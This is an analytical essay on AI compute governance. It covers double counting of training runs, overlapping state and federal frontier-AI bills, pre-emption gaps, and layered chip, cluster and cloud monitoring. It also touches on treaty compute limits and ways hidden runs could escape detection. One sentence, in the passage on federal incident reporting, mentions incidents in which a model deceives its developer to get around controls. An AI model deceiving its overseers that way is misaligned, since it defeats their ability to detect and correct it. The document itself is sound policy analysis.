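A company earns a carbon credit by cutting a tonne of emissions or removing a tonne from the air, and another company or country can buy the credit to help meet its own target. This creates another accounting problem, since there are three ways the same tonne can be counted twice.

| Error | With carbon credits | With training runs | Remedy for training runs |
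|---|---|---|---|
| Double issuance | Two programmes each issue a credit for the same tonne | Two registers list one run as if it were two | One number for each run |
| Double use | A company uses one credit to meet two obligations | A developer uses one compute permit for two runs | Cancel each permit after use |
| Double claiming | The seller's and buyer's countries both count the cut | Two countries count the same compute against their limits | Assign each unit to one country |

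Article 6 of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, deals with double claiming when countries trade emission cuts. The seller must add the tonnes it sold back to its own emissions total, and the buyer subtracts them from its total. These are called corresponding adjustments.

Suppose a project reduces one country's emissions from 100 tonnes to 90, and the country sells the 10-tonne cut to another that emits 50. Without an adjustment, both countries count the cut. The seller reports 90 tonnes and the buyer reports 40, for a total of 130, which is 10 less than they emitted. With the adjustment, the seller gives up its right to count the cut and reports 100, while the buyer still reports 40, so the total is the correct 140.

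The adjustment does not prevent the other two errors, double issuance and double use. If two programmes each issue 10 credits for the same project, both sales could be correctly adjusted and the second 10 credits would still represent no real cut in emissions. To prevent this, programmes need to check for duplicate projects before they issue credits. Serial numbers and a record of cancelled credits prevent the same credit from being used twice.

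Most carbon markets avoid trading across borders in this way. The OECD's *Effective Carbon Rates 2025* (2025) reports that more than 60 per cent of trading systems accept carbon credits but that only South Korea's accepts credits from projects abroad. Some are stricter. The Chinese city of Chongqing, for example, requires at least 80 per cent of the credits a company uses to come from projects in the city. Such limits make the accounting easier but rule out cheaper cuts elsewhere.

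Today's AI laws would need only the simplest of these remedies. When a law uses compute only to trigger duties, two countries can both regulate the same training run without either giving up its claim. A shared ledger could give each run one ID number and list every law that covers it, so anyone adding up the registers would know to count the run once. The ledger could also link each modified model to the model it came from and record only the new compute.

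A joint cap on compute would need something closer to a corresponding adjustment. Suppose a company based in country C trains a model with 30 units of compute, using 20 in country A and 10 in country B. If A and B count compute by location and C counts it by the developer's home country, the three together report 60 units. They could agree to count only by location, so A would report 20, B 10 and C none. They could instead count only by the developer's home country, but then A and B would have less reason to check what happens in their data centres.

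### Where training compute differs from carbon

Carbon markets cover so many polluters that much of their design aims to keep the number manageable. AI regulators don't have that problem with the largest models. In mid-2025, Epoch AI linked only twelve developers to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so a regulator could deal with each one directly. The best reasons for also regulating chip and cloud suppliers are to check developers' figures and to find unknown developers.

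The small number of developers also makes evidence harder to get. Chen and colleagues' main comparison used 427 regulated firms, enough to separate the effect of the rules from ordinary differences between companies, but twelve developers would be too few for that. If three of them finished runs just below a threshold, a regulator would have to look at their planning documents to find out whether it was avoidance or coincidence.

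Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. Fuel companies have long recorded their sales for tax purposes, and a power station is hard to hide. A training run takes place inside a data centre that may be doing many other things, and the developer usually wants to keep the run's size and methods from competitors. A shared ledger of runs would also attract spies. Even if it listed only each run's number, developer, dates and total compute, there are so few developers that these facts could reveal a company's plans. Leaving out the developers' names would not help much, because competitors could often guess them.

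Compute is also measured less precisely than carbon emissions. In Metcalf and Weisbach's figures, burning coal releases between 93 and 104 kilograms of carbon dioxide per unit of energy, depending on the type of coal, so a supplier that used the midpoint would be wrong by no more than about 6 per cent. The EU lets AI developers estimate their compute to within 30 per cent. If a company has a run of 10 units on one register and a run of 12 on another, these could be two runs or two honest estimates of the same run, and a regulator cannot tell which without a shared run number.

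Carbon accountants have also agreed on how to combine different gases. In the US figures for 2006, a tonne of methane counts as 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide, based on its warming effect over a century. Metcalf and Weisbach call the choice of a century somewhat arbitrary, but it lets everyone calculate the same total. AI has no accepted way to compare the compute used for pre-training, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation, and laws may differ on which of them to count. A ledger with a single compute figure for each run could therefore be right under one law and wrong under another. If developers entered each kind of compute separately, each regulator could calculate the total its law required.

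## How regimes can be fitted together

A shared ledger would help regulators count training runs, but it would not determine how many regimes should cover each one. Covering a run under a second regime costs money but provides a backup if the first fails.

### How much protection overlap gives

In a 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, the political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication in government, arguing that several unreliable agencies can together be very reliable if they fail independently. Suppose three regimes each miss a large training run with probability 0.2. If their failures are independent, all three miss it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. If all three use the same trigger, a run that escapes one escapes the others too, and the probability stays at 0.2.

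Real regimes usually have partly correlated failures. Suppose half of each regime's failures have a shared cause, such as a compute figure just below a common threshold. All three then miss a run with probability 0.101, and adding more regimes of the same kind cannot bring this below 0.1. Adding a regime with a different trigger would help more, even if it missed 40 per cent of runs. If its failures were unrelated to the others, the probability would fall to 0.04.

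The laws of California, New York and Illinois have nearly the same trigger, so their overlap helps mainly if one state enforces its law laxly.

Overlap can also change how regulators behave. In *Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law* (2006), the law professor Jacob Gersen treats shared authority as a tool legislatures can use deliberately, for example to make agencies compete. An agency that accepts a developer's compute estimate without checking it risks embarrassment if another agency checks.

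### What overlap costs

Each extra regime catches fewer additional runs than the one before. If failures are independent, the first regime in the example catches 80 runs out of 100, the second another 16, and the third about 3 more. Suppose a missed run causes $100 million of expected harm and each regime costs $5 million per run. The second regime then prevents $16 million of expected harm per run, but the third prevents only $3.2 million, which is less than it costs. The third would be worth having if the developer could reuse its existing paperwork and comply for $1 million.

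Regulators may also give conflicting orders. Several bills in Congress would give more federal agencies power over the same models. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The American AI Security Act would require developers to submit models to the National Security Agency (NSA) before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If both passed, the NSA could clear a model that Homeland Security then ordered shut down.

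The opposite danger is that nobody acts. In 2003 the law professor William Buzbee described a "regulatory commons", in which many governments could deal with a problem but each has reason to leave it to the others. If two regulators rely on each other and each one's chance of missing a training run rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the chance that both miss it is 0.25, assuming their misses are independent. A single attentive regulator would miss it with probability 0.2, so the pair does better only if each one's chance of missing the run stays below the square root of 0.2, or about 0.45.

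State attorneys general did not wait for each other to act after the Hugging Face break-in, but that was a public scandal, and investigating it brought them attention. Regulators get no such attention for checking a developer's compute calculations, so they are more likely to wait for each other there, which is the problem Buzbee describes. Governments could assign each training run a lead regulator and a deadline. If the lead regulator missed the deadline, another could take over.

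Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer could release the model if the government didn't finish in time. This protects developers from endless delay, but an overloaded agency would let models through unreviewed.

### Accepting another regime's work

Under SB 53, California can accept an equally strict federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, but no such rule exists yet. A draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 shows how hard it would be to match the states' rules. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft gave developers 15 days to report most incidents, as California does, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. It also left out incidents, covered in California, in which a model deceives its developer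 to get around controls. California could perhaps have accepted federal reports of stolen model weights but not of deception, so a state should be able to accept a federal rule for one kind of incident at a time.

Financial regulators have more experience fitting regimes together. After the 2008 crisis, the United States imposed new rules on swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange payments based on something like an interest rate. Foreign banks then faced both American rules and their own country's rules for the same business. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission allows substituted compliance, which lets a foreign dealer satisfy an American rule by following a comparable one at home. In December 2013 it accepted many company-wide rules, such as those on risk management, from six jurisdictions, but rules on individual trades only from the EU and Japan.

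AI regulators could start with company-wide duties such as protecting model weights. They could also accept each other's assessments of the risks that both regimes cover, though California would have to require a public version of the European assessment.

Substituted compliance can open a gap if it applies to a whole company. Suppose California exempted every developer that follows the EU's rules. A model used only by staff in San Francisco would lose its Californian coverage, even though the EU's rules probably don't apply to it. The exemption should therefore apply only to models that the other regime covers.

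Regulators can also keep their own rules but share one report. In the earlier example of stolen weights, one form filed within 72 hours could replace all four state reports. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would also combine the rules. Developers would report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026).

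Those attorneys general could also sue under the federal law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would pause a state's suit if the federal government sues over the same violations, and let it resume if the federal case is dismissed without a binding decision on the merits. Having many possible enforcers for a developer's single set of duties provides much of Landau's protection against a negligent regulator with little extra burden. The drawback is that more offices would hold sensitive documents. The bill exempts auditors' assessments from the federal Freedom of Information Act, but states would need matching exemptions for their copies.

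### A registry and a default regime

The FRONTIER Act's public registry would list developers but not their training runs. Regulators would learn more from the ledger of run numbers described earlier. If developers had to register each run as soon as they expected it to pass a notice threshold, regulators could also investigate any very large computing job that had no number.

A chip registry would help them find such jobs. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a unique ID for each advanced chip, records of every transfer and random audits. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how inspectors could use chip records to rule out a forbidden run by verifying enough of a data centre's declared work that the remaining chip-hours would be too few for such a run.

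For example, 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 40 per cent of peak speed perform about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. If inspectors verify 85 per cent of this work, the rest comes to 9 × 10²⁴ operations, too few for a run above the EU's threshold. If they verify only 80 per cent, the rest is 1.2 × 10²⁵, enough to hide such a run. Verifying 85 per cent is difficult. One method is to repeat part of the declared work on computers that both sides trust, but Scher and Thiergart think this would be hard to do. They think physical inspections, if governments allow them, can often make up for missing technology.

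A registry still needs a law that requires developers to use it. A default regime would apply to every large run that no other regime covers, or U ∖ (C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ …) in the earlier notation, so it would fill the gap without creating overlap. The country where the chips are located is a natural choice to administer it, because every run has a physical location. If a French company trained a model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in Paris and offered it only in Brazil, none of the five laws would cover the model. Under a default regime, the company would at least have to notify the French authorities and secure the weights.

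A developer might falsely claim that another country's regime already covers its training run. The default regime should therefore apply until the developer provides the run's number from that country's register.

Countries with no AI law would have to create the default regime first. As a strong incentive, Belfield suggests letting countries import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their rules for frontier AI. This would work best on countries with no other source of chips, and the governments that control chip exports would have to agree to it.

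### When pre-emption opens a gap

Pre-emption, in which a higher level of government displaces the laws of a lower one, removes duplicate duties most completely. But it opens a gap if it stops states from regulating training runs that the federal law doesn't cover.

The June draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would have removed some developers' state duties without replacing them. It bars states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", but its own safety duties apply only to frontier developers, those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had more than $50 million in revenue in the previous year. The start-up in case (d) of the six test cases trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, but its revenue is exactly $50 million, so it does not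 meet this definition. It would have lost its duties in all three states and gained none under federal law.

The ban would at first have changed little for models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, because the state laws barely cover them. But while it lasted, no state could have added a notice requirement at 10²⁵ operations, however much more efficient training became.

The draft's case for preempting state laws was reasonable above 10²⁶ operations. The three state laws share that threshold, so replacing them with one federal law at the same threshold would have removed most of the duplicate reports and lost little coverage of large companies. State attorneys general could still have enforced the federal rules. Critics objected mainly to the limit on future laws. Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said that the draft turned a floor into a federal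 ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

It was also unclear which state laws the draft would pre-empt. It left states free to regulate how people use AI, but the Future of Privacy Forum points out that a law about chatbots might require changes to how a developer trains or tests a model. Trahan's office said that the state frontier laws would be "federalized" while a California law on training-data summaries would be pre-empted, but Roll Call found no such distinction in the bill.

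A gap can also open when a federal law takes effect or expires. The June draft's ban on state laws and its transparency and audit duties would all have expired after three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The July version of the FRONTIER Act gives large developers a year after enactment to publish a safety framework. If Congress displaced the state laws on the day of enactment, no developer would have to maintain a framework under US law during that year. Congress could avoid this gap by displacing each state duty only when its federal replacement begins.

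### From a federal ceiling to a federal floor

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the sponsors had split the June draft into 11 bills by September. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which dropped the revenue test for basic duties and so would cover the start-up. The bill would bar states from adding obligations in three areas only: transparency about catastrophic risk, audits, and incident reporting. The summary from Trahan's office lists the laws of all three states as targets.

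However, the July bill was also flawed because it let officials raise its compute threshold but not lower it. It required them to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the threshold. As efficiency improved, the federal law would have covered fewer of the models with a given capability, and states could not have regulated the ones it missed.

Trahan's revised version, outlined on 19 November, would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), two other serious proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act, also leave stronger state laws in place. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors, one of whom is a Republican, announced their plan in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

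| Proposal | Main federal powers | Effect on state laws | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June | Published frameworks and outside audits every six months | Suspends laws on AI development for three years | Models below 10²⁶ and developers with revenue of $50 million or less |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Frameworks, audits and emergency orders | Bars new obligations in three areas | The threshold can rise but not fall |
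| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent evaluation, but no binding safety standards | Overrides weaker laws only | Disputes about which laws are weaker |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Keeps stronger laws | Use inside the company before release |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government testing before internal or public use, and power to block release | Keeps stronger laws | Most measures start after 18 months |

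The SAFE AI Act would add the most to existing law. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and officials could limit how fast capabilities grow or what developers put into training, which could include a ceiling on compute. If Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2027, most of it would not start until July 2028, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem. If the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold each year, one that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 7 × 10²⁴ by then. The bill keeps stronger state laws, so those would still apply in the meantime. Under the June draft, which banned such laws, the same delay would have left only the emergency powers in force.

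A federal floor needs a way to decide which of two laws is stronger. Suppose federal law allows 15 days to report an incident but covers many kinds of incident, while a state law allows 72 hours and covers fewer. Neither is stronger overall. Congress could have courts compare the laws one duty at a time and keep both when the answer is unclear. Developers would have some duplicate duties, but that is less harmful than losing a useful rule by mistake.

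The bills also differ on who can stop a model in an emergency. The July FRONTIER Act gives this power to the Commerce Secretary and prevents other federal officials from restricting a model on the same grounds. An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, including distilled models below the compute threshold. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Both designs prevent conflicting federal orders but leave no backup if the department fails to act.

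The AI Kill Switch Act would provide a backup for only some models. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Read literally, it would not cover a new model at launch, because the model would have earned nothing the year before. It also excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others, so it would probably have missed much of the Hugging Face break-in, which came to light two days before the bill was introduced.

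### Layers with different triggers

All these bills rely on developers to report their own training runs. If a developer hides a run, another law that relies on its reports won't help detect it. Suppose a cloud company would miss the run with probability 0.3 and a register of large data centres would miss it with probability 0.4. If those failures are independent, both would miss it with probability 0.12.

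| Layer | What triggers a report | What regulators learn | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Sale or transfer of advanced AI chips | Who could carry out a large run | What the chips are doing |
| Large clusters | Many chips at one site | Where a large run could take place | Smaller sites |
| Cloud customers | Heavy use of rented chips | Who is using many chips together | Companies with their own chips |
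| Developers | Compute, spending or capability | What the model is and how safe it is | Developers that don't report |
| Markets | Offering the model to customers | Which models people can use | Models used only internally |

Chip sales are the easiest place to start because so few companies are involved. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three suppliers, while each nuclear-related product under export controls has between 6 and 59. Records of new sales would not cover chips already in use, though. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, according to *How to Catch a GPU*.

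Records of the first sale also go out of date. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. A chip register would have to record later transfers and let inspectors check that the chips are where the owner says they are.

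For large clusters, regulators can check the register against satellite images and electricity records. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that satellites can reliably identify data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but are much less reliable for smaller ones. That many chips would perform about 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days at 40 per cent of peak speed. Detection that relies on finding large clusters works less well if developers spread training across many sites.

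Egan and Heim proposed the cloud layer in 2023, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Cloud companies would check the identity of customers who rent very large amounts of computing power and report suspicious activity, as banks must. This would help most with start-ups and foreign developers that rent chips, and least with the largest AI companies, some of which own their data centres. Governments would need to limit what cloud companies collect, because a customer's computing records can reveal its business plans.

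### Limits in treaty proposals

International agreements that ban large training runs would need several of these layers at once. *How to Catch a GPU* compares four proposals that give figures: Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Scher and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path*, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

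| Proposal | Ban on training above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Ban on computing speed above (FLOP/s) | Licence or monitoring above (speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | – | – | – |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴, or 10²³ for post-training | 10²² | – | 16 H100 chips |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

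Al Ramiah's and Scher's proposed limits would forbid a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while Miotti's and Aguirre's would allow it with a licence.

Speed limits can be stricter than they look. A cluster with a peak speed of 10¹⁹ operations per second has about 10,000 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of that speed, it would take almost eight years to perform 10²⁷ operations, so in practice Miotti's speed limit would prevent such a run long before the compute limit did. Aguirre's speed limit allows a cluster ten times as fast, which could finish the run in about nine and a half months. Speed may also be easier for inspectors to check than total compute, because they can count the chips before anyone uses them.

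*How to Catch a GPU* divides enforcement into three tasks for governments: preventing the use of monitored chips to break the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips that owners have hidden. It predicts that the search for hidden chips will fail first as compute limits are lowered. Under a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1,000 H100s could complete a forbidden training run in a month, and a data centre of that size looks much like an ordinary commercial building. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect tracking chips to be more reliable than looking for secret data centres. Whistleblowers could help with both.

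A strict limit covers more dangerous models but is harder to enforce. The four proposals also assume that dangerous capabilities will keep needing a lot of compute. Belfield accepts that the case for his design would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly, and Anthropic's disclosure suggests that they have.

### The six cases under a layered design

The table applies one possible design to the six cases. Under this design, chip sellers, cloud companies and data centres with at least 10,000 H100s keep records that regulators can compare. Every developer notifies the government where it trains before any run above 10²⁵ FLOP, including runs for internal use. A developer with any run above 10²⁶ has full safety duties for all its models above 10²⁵, whatever its revenue. US federal law sets minimum requirements, all US regulators share one report, and a default regime covers whatever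 the other rules don't. The table assumes that the United States, the EU and South Korea take part and that China doesn't.

| Case | Laws that apply without the design | Gap that closes | Duplicate duties that remain | What still escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Large US developer, 3 × 10²⁶, released worldwide | 5 | None to close | Separate US, EU and Korean filings | Nothing |
| (b) Same developer, 6 × 10²⁵, released worldwide | 1, plus whistleblower rules | Full US duties now apply | Similar risk assessments for the US and EU | Nothing |
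| (c) Same developer, 3 × 10²⁶, internal use only | 1 to 4 | US duties no longer depend on the state | Few | Possibly the EU's rules |
| (d) Start-up with $50 million revenue, 2 × 10²⁶ | 5, with lighter state duties | Full US duties replace the lighter ones | As in (a) | Large fines, if it cannot pay |
| (e) Chinese developer, 5 × 10²⁵, free weights in Europe | 1 | None | None | Effective enforcement |
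| (f) US federal laboratory, 2 × 10²⁶, own use | 0 | Notice to the government | None | Independent oversight |
| (f) Private New York university, 2 × 10²⁶, published weights | 2 to 4 | No academic exemption in US law | Similar filings abroad, if foreign laws apply | Possibly the EU's rules |

Case (b) changes the most. The same duties apply to the model as to the developer's largest one, so a company can't leave its best model uncovered by training it efficiently. In case (a), the shared report removes most of the duplication within the United States, but the developer still reports separately to Europe and South Korea. Substituted compliance could reduce the remaining duplication.

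The start-up in case (d) pays for the stronger coverage. If a full safety programme costs $5 million, as in the earlier example, the start-up would spend a tenth of its revenue on it, but less than 4 per cent of the $140 million it spent on the training run. A government that wanted to help small firms could subsidise the testing.

The design does little about case (e). If the Chinese developer rented chips from a cloud company in a participating country, that company would have to identify the developer. If the developer trained in China on its own chips, foreign regulators would know at most who first bought the chips. The EU could still demand an assessment, but it could not recall the published weights. Only an agreement with China, or Chinese rules that other countries trusted, would fill this gap.

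Case (f) depends on whether the government is willing to regulate itself. The July FRONTIER Act defines a frontier developer as an entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce, and it excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so it would probably not cover the laboratory. The default regime could require the laboratory to notify officials in another department who have security clearance, but a president could exempt it from that requirement too.

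The six cases include no run below 10²⁵ FLOP. The small laboratory in the earlier example, whose run used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would not file a notice under this design, and regulators would probably not pick it out from the cloud and cluster records. They could test any widely used model that performs unexpectedly well, but only after its release.
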